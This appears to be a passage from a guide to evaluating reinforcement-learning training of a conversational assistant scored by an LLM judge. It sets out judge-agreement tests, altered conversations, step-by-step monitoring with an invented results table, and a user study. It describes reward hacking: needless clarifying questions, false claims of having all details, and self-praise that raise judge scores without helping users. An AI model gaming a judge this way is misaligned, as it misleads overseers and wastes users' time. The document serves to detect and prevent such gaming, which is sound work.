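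Before training, the team should measure how accurate the judge is and which mistakes the policy is likely to find:

1. Two people compare 400 pairs of conversations that start from the same message. Half the messages are clear requests that need no questions. The team uses 200 pairs to tune the judge and keeps the other 200 for a final test of agreement, measured with kappa. If the judge is not clearly better than chance on those 200, training should not start.
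2. The team makes altered copies of 300 good conversations. One set has an added needless question, another a repeated question, and others a warm closing or a claim such as "I now have all the details I need". It counts how often each change raises the grade. If none of the 300 copies gets a higher grade, the true rate is probably below 1%, the point at which a 50-token question starts to pay for itself under CollabLLM's penalty for documents.
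3. The team counts how often the untrained policy already shows each habit. If 8% of its replies contain a needless question and the judge rewards 30% of those, the exposure is 0.08 × 0.30 × 256, or about 6 undeserved rewards per step. The team should then change the rubric and repeat the test before training.

The training prompts should include clear requests too. Otherwise, the policy may never learn when to answer without asking.

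During training, the team tests the policy every 25 steps on 300 fixed opening messages, half of which are again clear. A different model plays the user, preferably one fitted to real people's messages. A held-out judge without access to the rubric compares the resulting conversations with the starting model's. The table shows invented results from four of these tests.

| Measure | Start | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 |
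|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge's interactivity score | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Closeness to the reference letter | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Held-out judge prefers the trained policy | – | 58% | 57% | 46% |
| Clear requests that get a needless question | 6% | 7% | 17% | 35% |

The run should stop at step 200. The interactivity score is still rising, but the letters are no better than at step 100, and the share of clear requests that get a needless question has risen from 7% to 17%. With 150 clear requests, that rise is unlikely to be chance. The held-out judge doesn't show a problem until step 300. The team should return to the model from step 100, find out what the judge is rewarding, and fix it before continuing.

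Two people should also read the 30 highest-scoring conversations at each test, looking for tricks that earn a high grade without helping the user. If a trick appears in 10% of such conversations, they have a 96% chance of seeing it. The run should stop if they find one, even if every other measure looks good. These checks have to continue until training ends, because self-praise in CHERRL took more than 450 steps to appear.

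After training, the team needs a study with people who bring their own tasks and can leave whenever they like. The study should compare the trained assistant with the starting model, prompted to ask useful questions, and with a model trained on the same reward without the interactivity score. Detecting a preference of 57% to 43% takes about 400 independent comparisons with each of these two models. The team should also record how long people take, how often they have to repeat themselves, and whether they notice mistakes planted in some of the letters.

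If people do as well with the model trained without the interactivity score as with the one trained on it, the team should remove that score from the reward. If people prefer the trained assistant but miss more of the planted mistakes when using it, the team should not release it yet.
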